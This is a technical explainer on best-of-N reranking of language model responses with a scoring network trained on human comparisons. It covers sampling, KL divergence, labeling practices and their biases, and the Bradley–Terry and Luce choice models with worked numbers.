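# Reranking a language model's responses with a network trained on human choices

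## A language model, a network that scores it, and a person who chooses

Reranking steers a language model's output without altering the model. The model generates several responses to the same request, a second neural network scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. The second network is trained on the choices of a person who has compared many small sets of responses and picked the best of each. A related technique uses such a network while a response is still being generated, to make some next words more likely and others less likely. The network only approximates what people would choose, and this causes most of the problems with both techniques.

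The base model is the language model that generates the responses, whether or not it has already been fine-tuned. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed. A candidate is one complete response drawn from the base model, and the scoring network is the second network, which scores the candidates.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, such a model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The result is the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according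 to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until an end marker comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

One prompt can yield many different candidates because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a response is 24 tokens long and the most probable token has a 60% chance at every step. The chance of drawing the most probable token all 24 times is 0.6²⁴, about 1 in 210,000. Two draws will almost always differ at some token, and from then on the model continues each from a different text. Ziegler and colleagues print three continuations of a story in which three people walk up to the counter of a police station. In the first, a character introduces herself and her friend.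 In the second, someone asks to speak to the officer, and the third opens with an offer of help.

Temperature controls how much the draws vary. The program divides every logit by the temperature, T, before computing the probabilities. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at T = 1, 88% and 12% at T = 0.5, and 62% and 38% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so the candidates become identical and the scoring network has nothing to choose between. Ziegler and colleagues used T = 0.7 for their story continuations. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) chose 0.8 for *WebGPT*, an OpenAI system that answered questions using a text-based web browser, after tuning the value with human evaluations.

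### Scoring finished and unfinished text

Developers usually make a scoring network from a language model by replacing its last layer, which produces the logits, with a layer that produces a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the simplest version as r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt x and response y together (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2) and η holds the weights of the new layer.

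A reward model is a scoring network that takes in a complete response and gives it one number. A value network takes in an unfinished response and predicts what the reward model will give the finished one. In the notation of Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the target is

r(x, y₀…ₖ) = E[ r(x, y) | x, y₀…ₖ ],

the average final score over all the ways in which the text might go on after token k. If 70% of the continuations of some half-sentence end up with a score of −1 and 30% end up with +1, the value of the half-sentence is −0.4. This is a forecast, and it depends on which model writes the rest. An awkward opening has a high value if the base model nearly always recovers from it.

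An ordinary reward model makes a poor value network because training fits only its output at the last token. Nikulkov trained seven reward models in the standard way. Between 84% and 94% of the time, they identified which complete response people or an automated judge had preferred. Given only the first half of each response, they did so 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Two extra training terms, which pull the intermediate outputs towards the final score and towards each other, raised the largest model's accuracy on half-responses from 60.1% to 88.9%. That model has 32 billion parameters. The accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%, so a project with small hardware may not get the larger gain.

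Some evidence points the other way. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), an ordinary reward model's scores on partial text correlated with its final scores at 0.51 after the first block of tokens and at 0.97 after the third. But this was one reward model on 50 prompts, and a correlation across prompts can be high just because some prompts get high scores whatever the response. Nikulkov's test, predicting which of two responses to the same prompt will turn out better, is closer to what a system needs when it decides how to continue.

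People use the terms "value model" and "reward model" loosely. *Merge and Guide* (2025) calls both "guidance models", along with process reward models, which score each completed step of, say, a mathematical proof. It chooses value models for ordinary prose because prose has no clearly defined steps.

The term "value model" also has a third use, which causes more confusion than the other two. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that many projects have used to fine-tune language models on a learned reward. PPO trains a value model alongside the language model to predict the reward. After each response, the algorithm makes the response's tokens more probable if the reward was higher than predicted and less probable if it was lower. Subtracting the prediction makes these updates much less noisy. In this use, the value model only helps with training and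 does not select responses in the finished system. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started theirs from a copy of the reward model and kept it separate from the language model they were training. Most developers discard the value model after training, or never save it. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) argues against this, because steering during generation requires a network that can evaluate partial text.

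### How far the output has moved

Any steering changes how often each response comes out, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the size of the change. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

summed over every possible outcome y. Suppose the base model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the steered system answers "yes" 90% of the time. Then the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. A system that left the odds alone would score 0, and one that always answered "yes" would score ln 2, about 0.69. The order matters: with P and Q swapped, the 90% example gives 0.51.

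Summing over every possible paragraph is infeasible, so people sample responses from the steered model and average the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under that model and its probability under the original. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their training to reach an average of 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. Ten nats means that a typical continuation is e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, times as probable under the steered model as under the original. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

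KL divergence measures the size of the change from the base model but doesn't measure quality, so gibberish and excellent prose can both lie 10 nats away. It is worth tracking because the base model's probabilities are a rough guide to what ordinary text looks like. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) uses a reward model to steer a pre-trained model with frozen weights. According to the paper, a search for the highest reward alone can concentrate on unnatural text that the base model would hardly ever produce. Its method aims instead for a distribution that stays near the base model and leans towards higher reward.

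### The loop, once through

Someone types: write a note to my neighbour about his dog barking at night.

First, the system samples four candidate notes from the base model. Note A is stiff and cites the council's noise rules. Note B is friendly, gives the hours and suggests a chat. Note C is also friendly but digresses into dog breeds, and note D is addressed to the dog.

Second, a person reads all four notes and picks B. This is a choose-one judgement; with only two notes, it would have been a pairwise choice.

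Third, the prompt, the four notes and the pick go into a file as one record, and training adjusts the scoring network so that B's score rises relative to the other three. One record can't show why the person chose B. They may have liked its friendliness, its brevity, the word "chat" or something else that sets it apart, and only many records over many prompts can separate these reasons. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that 5,000 picks were enough for simple changes of style and that 60,000 were used for summaries.

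Fourth, some weeks later, the same request comes in again. The base model, unchanged, generates four new notes that no person has judged, and the scoring network gives each a number. The values here are invented for illustration:

| New candidate | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Polite, mentions 2 a.m., asks to talk | 1.3 |
| Polite, never mentions the dog | 0.4 |
| Threatens to call the police | −1.1 |
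| Polite, mentions 2 a.m., asks to talk, three times as long | 1.6 |

Fifth, the system returns the last note. Sampling N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-N; here N = 4. The person from the second step might well have preferred the first note. If the notes picked earlier happened to be longer, the scoring network will have learned to score longer notes higher, as well as polite ones, and no person checks its choice at this step.

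### The same picks, used to change the model

Fine-tuning on human choices uses the same choices as reranking, but it changes the base model's weights to make better responses more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Reranking omits the third step, so the language model's weights stay the same.

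Reranking saves considerable computation by avoiding reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days, to train a model of 6.7 billion parameters this way. Reranking doesn't save the thousands of hours that their labelers spent, because the reward model needs the labels either way. It also takes more computation per request, since a fine-tuned model generates one response while a best-of-64 system generates 64 and scores them all. This hardly matters for a hobby project with a few hundred requests a day, but it may be the deciding factor for a service with millions of users.

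Reranking is much easier to undo than fine-tuning. If the operator returns the first candidate without scoring it, the output is exactly the base model's. The operator can also weaken the selection for a single request by lowering N, the number of candidates, or use a different scoring network for a different user. Undoing fine-tuning requires loading a saved copy of the old weights, and changing how strongly the reward shaped the model generally requires another training run.

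Reranking cannot return a response the base model never proposes. In an example from Lambert, the pre-trained 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then runs on into Florida politics, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a fine-tuned model of the same size, answers in two sentences. A network scoring Llama's responses would mostly be choosing the least rambling one. Nakano and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 human demonstrations of how to search and answer before using a reward model to select among its answers.

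The two uses also have different requirements for the reward model, so its performance in one doesn't reliably predict its performance in the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, the same model can do worse than a less accurate one.

### Where the method came from

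Learning a reward from human comparisons came to prominence outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. One network learned a reward from the answers while another learned to act to obtain it. Earlier researchers had tried this on much simpler tasks; the advance was that people needed to judge less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. The team asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text and had people choose among four continuations, instead of between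 two clips, to get more information from each reading of the prompt.

Both projects used the learned reward for reinforcement learning, and both also used reranking, a simpler alternative. Stiennon and colleagues trained their main summarizers with PPO. To see how different measures of quality held up as selection increased, they sampled N summaries and kept the one with the highest score. Nakano and colleagues then used reranking in their best system, which returned the highest-scoring of 64 answers. People preferred these answers to the same model's answers without reranking 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from reinforcement learning on the same reward model.

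## How people's choices between responses are collected

A scoring network learns what people prefer only from a record of their choices. If they chose in a hurry, or answered a slightly different question from the one the developer had in mind, the network learns to reproduce those choices instead of the preferences the developer meant to measure.

### The labeling screen

The labeler, the person who makes the choices, sees a prompt with two or more candidate responses below it. In a chat, the labeler also needs the conversation so far. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In that work, labelers saw the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest responses.

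The program puts the candidates in random order. If the left-hand text always came from one model or one temperature setting, a habit of clicking left would look like a preference for that model or setting. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a labeling task with 50 online participants and randomized left and right separately for every pair.

The instructions given to labelers are often short. For cheerful story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to choose the most positive and happy continuation, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator. They ruled out sexually explicit or offensive text, however cheerful. For descriptive continuations, they told labelers to count only physical details. Labelers also studied about 50 comparisons that the researchers had already answered, so the instructions didn't have to cover every case.

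The labeler then clicks on the best response. Two further buttons are useful. "Tie" means that the labeler has read both responses and finds them equally good, while "skip" means that they can't judge, perhaps because the prompt is about tax law. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) assigns 0 to indifference and 1 or −1 to a preference for one response or the other. Without these buttons, the labeler has to pick a response anyway, and a random choice is recorded in the same way as a firm preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places labelers' answers on a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones shaped by context, to answers with no preference behind them.

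Ziegler and colleagues' records contain the prompt, the four candidates and the number of the chosen candidate. A small project would benefit from also recording the order in which the candidates appeared on screen, the labeler's name, the time taken, and the model and temperature that produced the candidates. Recording these details during labeling takes almost no effort, and nobody can reconstruct them later.

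### Why compare, and not give marks out of ten

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate responses from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice between responses, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert one person's ratings into another's. When many ratings were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training because labelers adjusted to the new kinds of text the changing model produced. In experiments on artificial tasks, choices were almost as useful as ratings.

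Liu, Shi and Sun note that tone, politeness and creativity are hard to capture in a single correct response, and that people can often compare two responses much more easily than they can write an ideal one.

A comparison shows only how good a response is relative to the others. If all four notes about the barking dog are rude, the labeler picks the least rude, and the record looks the same as if all four had been excellent. Liu, Shi and Sun put this mathematically: pairwise choices reveal only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score predicts the same choices. This doesn't affect best-of-N, since adding a constant to every candidate's score doesn't change which one scores highest, but it matters to an operator who wants the system to return nothing when every candidate is bad. Nie and colleagues collected some of the missing information by asking labelers direct questions,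 such as whether a response refused a request it should have met or repeated a stock phrase. They also had labelers rewrite poor responses.

### Two candidates, four, or a full ranking

A choice between two responses carries at most 1 bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Picking one of four responses carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking of all four carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

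If a labeler picks B out of A, B, C and D, the choice shows that B beats each of the others, but not how A, C and D rank among themselves. Those three have six possible orders, which account for the remaining 2.6 bits of a full ranking. The three results are also not as good as three separate pairwise choices, because they come from a single judgement and a labeler who misreads B gets all three wrong.

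How much a person must read for each bit of information depends on the length of the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues cut articles and Reddit posts to 500 tokens and limited summaries to 75. The dog note example is the reverse, with a prompt of perhaps 12 tokens and notes of perhaps 150.

| Format | Most it can carry | Summaries: tokens read | Per bit | Dog notes: tokens read | Per bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
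| Choose between two | 1 bit | 650 | 650 | 312 | 312 |
| Choose one of four | 2 bits | 800 | 400 | 612 | 306 |
| Rank four | 4.6 bits | 800 | 174 | 612 | 133 |

With a long prompt, four candidates are clearly better than two. With a short prompt, there is almost no advantage, and a pair is easier to keep in mind. The table counts only reading, which makes ranking look like the least work. Labelers also have to compare the candidates. Finding the best of four takes three comparisons, while sorting all four can take five, some of them between middling candidates that the labeler has no strong feelings about.

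Real answers carry much less information than these maximums. If a pairwise choice is wrong a quarter of the time, it carries about 0.19 bits. A slower, more careful labeler may therefore provide as much information as several fast ones.

### The founding study and its labels

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project is the founding study of best-of-four labeling for language-model text. The researchers bought their labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The researchers counted only the labels they used, so their totals understate the human effort. In a short project, checking can easily take more work than labeling.

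On the two style tasks, models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 picks performed about equally well, while those trained on fewer than 5,000 did worse. The study suggests this is because pre-trained language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few labels, as earlier work had shown. The picks are then mostly needed to identify a quality the network can already detect.

For summaries, increasing the number of picks from 30,000 to 60,000 brought no clear gain. Labelers preferred the model trained with 60,000 picks over the one trained with 30,000 in 62% of comparisons on news articles, but in only 40% on Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that these mixed results were due to noise.

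Two of the researchers labeled a sample of the same items and agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picks among four options. The paper's main text reports that the researchers agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. A table in the appendix instead lists those two figures as the agreement between pairs of hired labelers, and lists 44% and 38% for agreement between a researcher and a labeler. In both versions, the hired labelers' picks matched the researchers' far less often than the researchers' picks matched each other.

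### How labelers came to reward copying

Labelers were instructed to treat a summary as bad if it contained information that wasn't in the text, but the instructions didn't cover copying. A summary made of whole sentences from the source is nearly always accurate, and the language model trained on the labelers' choices became what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries from each set and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 on each set for the original model.

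Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. OpenAI reports that its researchers disagreed and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly and copying is quick to check, so they could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Labelers also favored a baseline that copied the first three sentences over the trained model, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

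The training captured what the labelers rewarded, so more labels from the same people under the same instructions would have strengthened the copying. A sentence about copying in the instructions, or a narrower question, could have helped. The researchers suggest asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worst and still agree that both flaws are real.

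A person who labels responses for their own project avoids the gap between researcher and hired labeler, but after 400 comparisons in an evening, they too will have found a quick rule for choosing.

### Disagreement, position and length

Recent studies suggest that people's choices between AI responses are less stable than they look. Wu gave each participant 20 pairs of responses. After four of the choices, Wu showed participants the rejected response on the next page, labelled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. Participants raised no objection in 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

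The experiment doesn't prove that people had no preferences. The justification page showed only one response, so a participant who trusted the website had little reason to suspect a swap, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of it. The same study has more direct evidence about labels, because its pairs came from a public collection of human choices that Anthropic had gathered. Participants agreed with those choices only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

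Clear criteria seem to help annotators agree. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged each item against a written criterion and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the team also discarded 23% of its samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the students couldn't agree on a winner. A project training a network for ordinary, messy requests has to keep some hard cases.

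Some disagreement between people arises without anyone making an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews work that traces it to ambiguous wording and to differences in what people value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one reader who wants a detailed answer and another who finds it too long. Pooling such conflicting choices can mislead a reward model. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on surface features such as text format.

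When several people judge the same pair, storing their votes separately is better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes into fractions, so that three votes out of four become 0.75 instead of a plain win. A lone labeler can also collect several votes on a pair by repeating some old comparisons a few weeks later, in a different order. The repeats also show whether the labeler's standards have shifted, a problem for which the textbook recommends regular calibration tasks.

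Position affects people's choices even when the options are the same. Wu describes a 1977 experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Two recent measurements of the effect of order used language models as judges, so they can't show how large the effect is in people. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order alone decided a median of 40% of items across 27 runs, but the direction varied. One judge chose the second text nine times in ten, while another usually chose the first. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), moving the response that humans had preferred from first place to second raised the AI judge's agreement with them from 63.03% to 69.30%. Anyone who uses a model to save on labeling needs to run each pair in both orders.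 For human labelers, random order is usually enough, because it turns a position habit into noise, which makes each label less reliable but doesn't favor any kind of text.

Random order doesn't correct for length, and a longer answer can look more helpful even when it isn't. Nie and colleagues filtered their pairs by difference in length and in number of emojis before training. If the labeler really does want shorter answers, though, the filter removes some of the evidence of that preference.

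### Candidates that begin the same way

Two independently written notes about the dog differ in so many ways that we can't tell from one choice what decided it. Suppose instead that the base model writes one opening, "Hi, I live next door, and your dog has been barking at night", and continues it twice, once offering to talk and once threatening to call the council. A person's choice between these two notes is fairly clear evidence of whether they prefer the offer or the threat.

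When two candidates share an opening, there are fewer possible explanations for the labeler's choice between them. With a linear score r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, training on pairs uses only the difference φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), so any feature with the same value in both candidates drops out. A shared opening makes many features equal or nearly equal. The labeler also has to read the opening only once. Training a value network requires this kind of comparison, between continuations of the same unfinished text.

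If every pair shares its opening, the labels contain no information about which openings are good. Candidates that branch too late may hardly differ. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, includes a pair in which the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment and the responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a choice between them gives almost no information. A more useful pair for the same prompt was "positive" and "Neutral." A sensible collection would mix independent candidates with ones that branch at various points.

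### Once, in batches or continuously

A project can collect all its labels before training or keep collecting them as the system changes. Ziegler and colleagues tried both and found no difference on the style tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained with continuous collection 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results.

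Continuous collection was hard to run. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's answers might already have been used in training. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it. The researchers concluded that collecting labels in batches was the right compromise, with each large set checked and used for training before the next was collected using the new model.

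One reason to collect choices again is that fine-tuning changes the language model, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike anything the labelers saw. This applies less to reranking, because a fixed base model keeps drawing candidates from the same distribution, provided that people send similar prompts. But best-of-N returns only the top of that distribution. A random set of four candidates has only about a 6% chance of including one from the top 1/64, which is roughly where the winner of a best-of-64 selection lies. A second batch of choices is therefore still worthwhile if they are between candidates that the first scoring network ranked highly.

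### Choosing which pairs to label

The developer can also choose the pairs of responses that the network is likely to learn the most from, which is called active learning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for this when each label needs an expert, as in medicine.

For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues' system samples 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small extra output networks, each starting from different random weights, and each estimates how likely a person is to prefer the first response in a pair. The system asks a person to choose between the two responses in the pair on which these estimates vary most. If half the estimates are 95% and the other half 5%, the person's choice will show which half is wrong, whereas it would add little information if all 100 were 50%.

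With this method, fewer than 20,000 choices gave results as good as 200,000 choices collected once from the original model. However, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback simulated all the choices and also judged the final results. The simulated choices therefore lacked the errors people make when they are tired or habitually click the response on the left. Part of the reduction also came from updating the language model along the way, which a reranking project doesn't do. The paper cites an earlier study in which choosing uncertain pairs significantly improved the reward model even though the language model stayed fixed. The team's projection that a million choices could one day match a billion is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

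Researchers can also choose questions by criteria other than uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, focus questions on the score differences that matter most for improving the output. For reranking, this means asking people to compare two strong candidates rather than two weak ones. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) prioritizes kinds of response that earlier comparisons have barely covered.

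All these methods can end up selecting close calls, where people are least reliable. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set, reversing the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. A project that selects difficult pairs should offer a tie button and get a second opinion on some of them. It should also set aside some randomly chosen pairs for testing, because accuracy on difficult pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary ones.

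### Clicks, regenerations and thumbs up

People using a finished system give some indication of what they think of its responses when they copy one, ask for another, press a thumbs-up button or leave. This feedback is plentiful and needs no labelers, but every signal also depends on things other than the quality of the response.

Nie and colleagues recorded whether users continued the conversation within ten minutes, reacted with a heart or a thumb, or wrote a comment. They trained networks to predict these signals, but in the end used only two, continuing and thumbs up, to help select training examples. Labelers' pairwise choices remained the main source of reward because the users' signals were still noisy after heavy filtering.

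For a chat character, continuing the conversation is close to what Meta wanted. With the dog note, it may be a sign of dissatisfaction, since a satisfied user copies the note and leaves while a dissatisfied one stays to ask for something shorter. Regenerating is also ambiguous, because some people do it when the first response was bad and others do it to have a few to choose from. Even when someone regenerates and keeps the second version, the result isn't a clean pairwise choice, because the order wasn't random and the person may have just grown tired of looking.

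A lack of action is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user can be happy with a response without copying it, so the logs contain no definite negative examples. Whether users act also depends on the kind of response. People copy code because they need it elsewhere, but they rarely copy advice, even when it is good.

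Users' follow-up messages are more informative. *WildReward* (2026) extracted about 186,000 labeled responses from them, but had to correct for users who reacted badly when a model rightly refused a request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of follow-up messages helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. For a small project, the safest use of these signals may be to find prompts that the model handles badly and give them to a labeler.

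### How many labels a project needs now

Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 choices to train a reward model built from GPT-2, with 774 million parameters. Scoring networks now usually start from larger and better language models, which should reduce the number of choices needed, but the published figures don't show by how much. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trained scoring networks with 1 to 8 billion parameters on public sets of roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues started from a model with 9 billion parameters and reportedly needed just under 20,000 simulated choices to match their 200,000-choice baseline. Neither figure is a minimum, and both projects aimed at broad preferences, the second using prompts that ranged from creative writing to mathematics. Learning one person's taste in one kind of text is closer to Ziegler and colleagues' 2019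 style tasks.

A team can test whether it needs more labels by setting aside 200 random comparisons, training one network on half of the remaining labels and another on all of them, and measuring how often each network predicts people's choices in the 200 comparisons. If doubling the labels raises accuracy from 62% to 70%, more labeling will probably help. A rise from 69% to 71% means little, because with 200 comparisons the margin of error on each figure is about plus or minus six points.

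A labeler's consistency limits how often a network can match their picks. If they repeat their earlier pick 75% of the time, even a perfect network can match at most 75% to 85% of their picks. The limit is 75% if they are certain about half the pairs and guess on the rest, and 85% if they are equally unsure about all of them.

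## Training the scoring network on the choices

The scoring network gives each candidate response a number, but the people who compared the candidates only made choices. Training therefore uses a rule that converts the candidates' scores into the probability that a person would pick each one. The training program adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people actually made more probable.

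### From scores to choice probabilities

For two candidates, the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate a positive worth u and assumes that people choose in proportion to it, so A beats B with probability u_A / (u_A + u_B). A network's output can be negative, so developers treat it as the logarithm of the worth and set u = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

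P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. That chance rises to 73% when A's score is 1 point higher than B's, and to 95% when it is 3 points higher.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the same formula from assumptions about labelers. They assume that each response has one fixed value, but that a randomly drawn labeler misjudges it by an amount that depends on the labeler. The labeler picks whichever response seems better, so A wins if its lead in value exceeds the difference between the two errors. If that difference follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one, A's probability of winning follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is an older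 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose curve has nearly the same shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from uncertain scores and also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case.

Duncan Luce's choice rule, from 1959, extends the idea to larger sets:

P(choose i) = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j),

where the sum runs over all the candidates on the screen. Suppose the network gives four notes the scores 1.2, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 3.320, 1.221, 0.741 and 1.649, which add up to 6.931, so the predicted chances are 0.479, 0.176, 0.107 and 0.238.

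For full rankings, the Plackett–Luce model applies Luce's rule repeatedly, first to all four notes, then to the three that remain, then to the last two. The ranking first, fourth, second, third has probability 0.479 × 0.457 × 0.622, or about 0.136. If all 24 possible rankings were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.042.

### The loss

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a single choice it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's pick:

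loss = −ln P(the person's pick).

Minimizing the sum of these losses is the same as maximizing the probability of all the recorded choices together. Equation 1 in Ziegler and colleagues' paper omits the minus sign, so minimizing it as printed would make the chosen responses less probable.

If the person picks the first of the four notes, the loss is −ln 0.479 = 0.736. If they pick the third, it is 2.236, because the network gave that choice a lower probability. Had the screen shown only the first two notes and the person picked the first, the loss would have been ln(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.313. A network that gives every note the same score has an average loss of ln 2 = 0.693 on pairs and ln 4 = 1.386 on sets of four, so a training loss stuck near these values means that the network isn't learning.

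Each gradient step raises the chosen note's score in proportion to one minus its predicted chance of being chosen, and lowers every other note's score in proportion to that note's own predicted chance.

| Note | Score | Predicted chance | Push if the person picks note 1 | Push if the person picks note 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.479 | +0.521 | −0.479 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.176 | −0.176 | −0.176 |
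| 3 | −0.3 | 0.107 | −0.107 | +0.893 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.238 | −0.238 | −0.238 |

The pushes add up to zero, and they are larger when the pick is surprising. If only the first two notes were on the screen and the person picked the first, the pushes would be +0.269 on the first note and −0.269 on the second.

The program can change scores only by changing the network's weights, which are the same for every text. Raising one note's score therefore also raises the scores of texts that the network represents in a similar way, so choices between old notes affect the scores of new ones.

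### What a score means

Choices determine only the differences between scores, because a number added to every score cancels in Luce's fraction. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, that number can be different for every prompt. The network could add 3 to every note about a dog and subtract 5 from every poem, and it would fit the choices just as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, points out that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. A note that scores 1.3 therefore isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 0.4. An operator who sets a minimum score for returning a response has to check that minimum against responses that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable.

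Comparing responses to different prompts would give their scores a common zero level. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt, and argue that comparing across prompts can produce a better reward model. But it is odd to ask a labeler whether one response is better as a poem than another is as a note.

The size of the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins. Doubling every score turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 2 and raises that chance from 73% to 88%. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base model's responses, because they wanted a consistent scale for trading the score off against a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, rescaling never changes the winner, but the gaps no longer give the network's predicted probabilities.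 If the original scores had a standard deviation of 2, a lead of 2 becomes a lead of 1, and the formula gives 73% where the network had predicted 88%. Reading the gaps as confidence therefore requires the original scores.

### The body, the head and the number of passes

A reward model consists of a pretrained language model, called the body, and a new part that outputs the score, called the head. Ziegler and colleagues used a single linear layer with random starting weights as the head, which took as input the 1,280 numbers in GPT-2's final state. The network scores each candidate separately, and only the loss function compares the scores.

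The first decision is whether to train the body too. If the body stays frozen, a program can compute its output for every response once and store it. With a linear head, training is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, and a laptop can do it in seconds. However, the head can only reweight features that the body already computes. It can also overfit badly. Llama 7B provides 4,096 features, so a head trained on 1,000 choices has more weights than choices and could normally reproduce even random labels perfectly. The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights.

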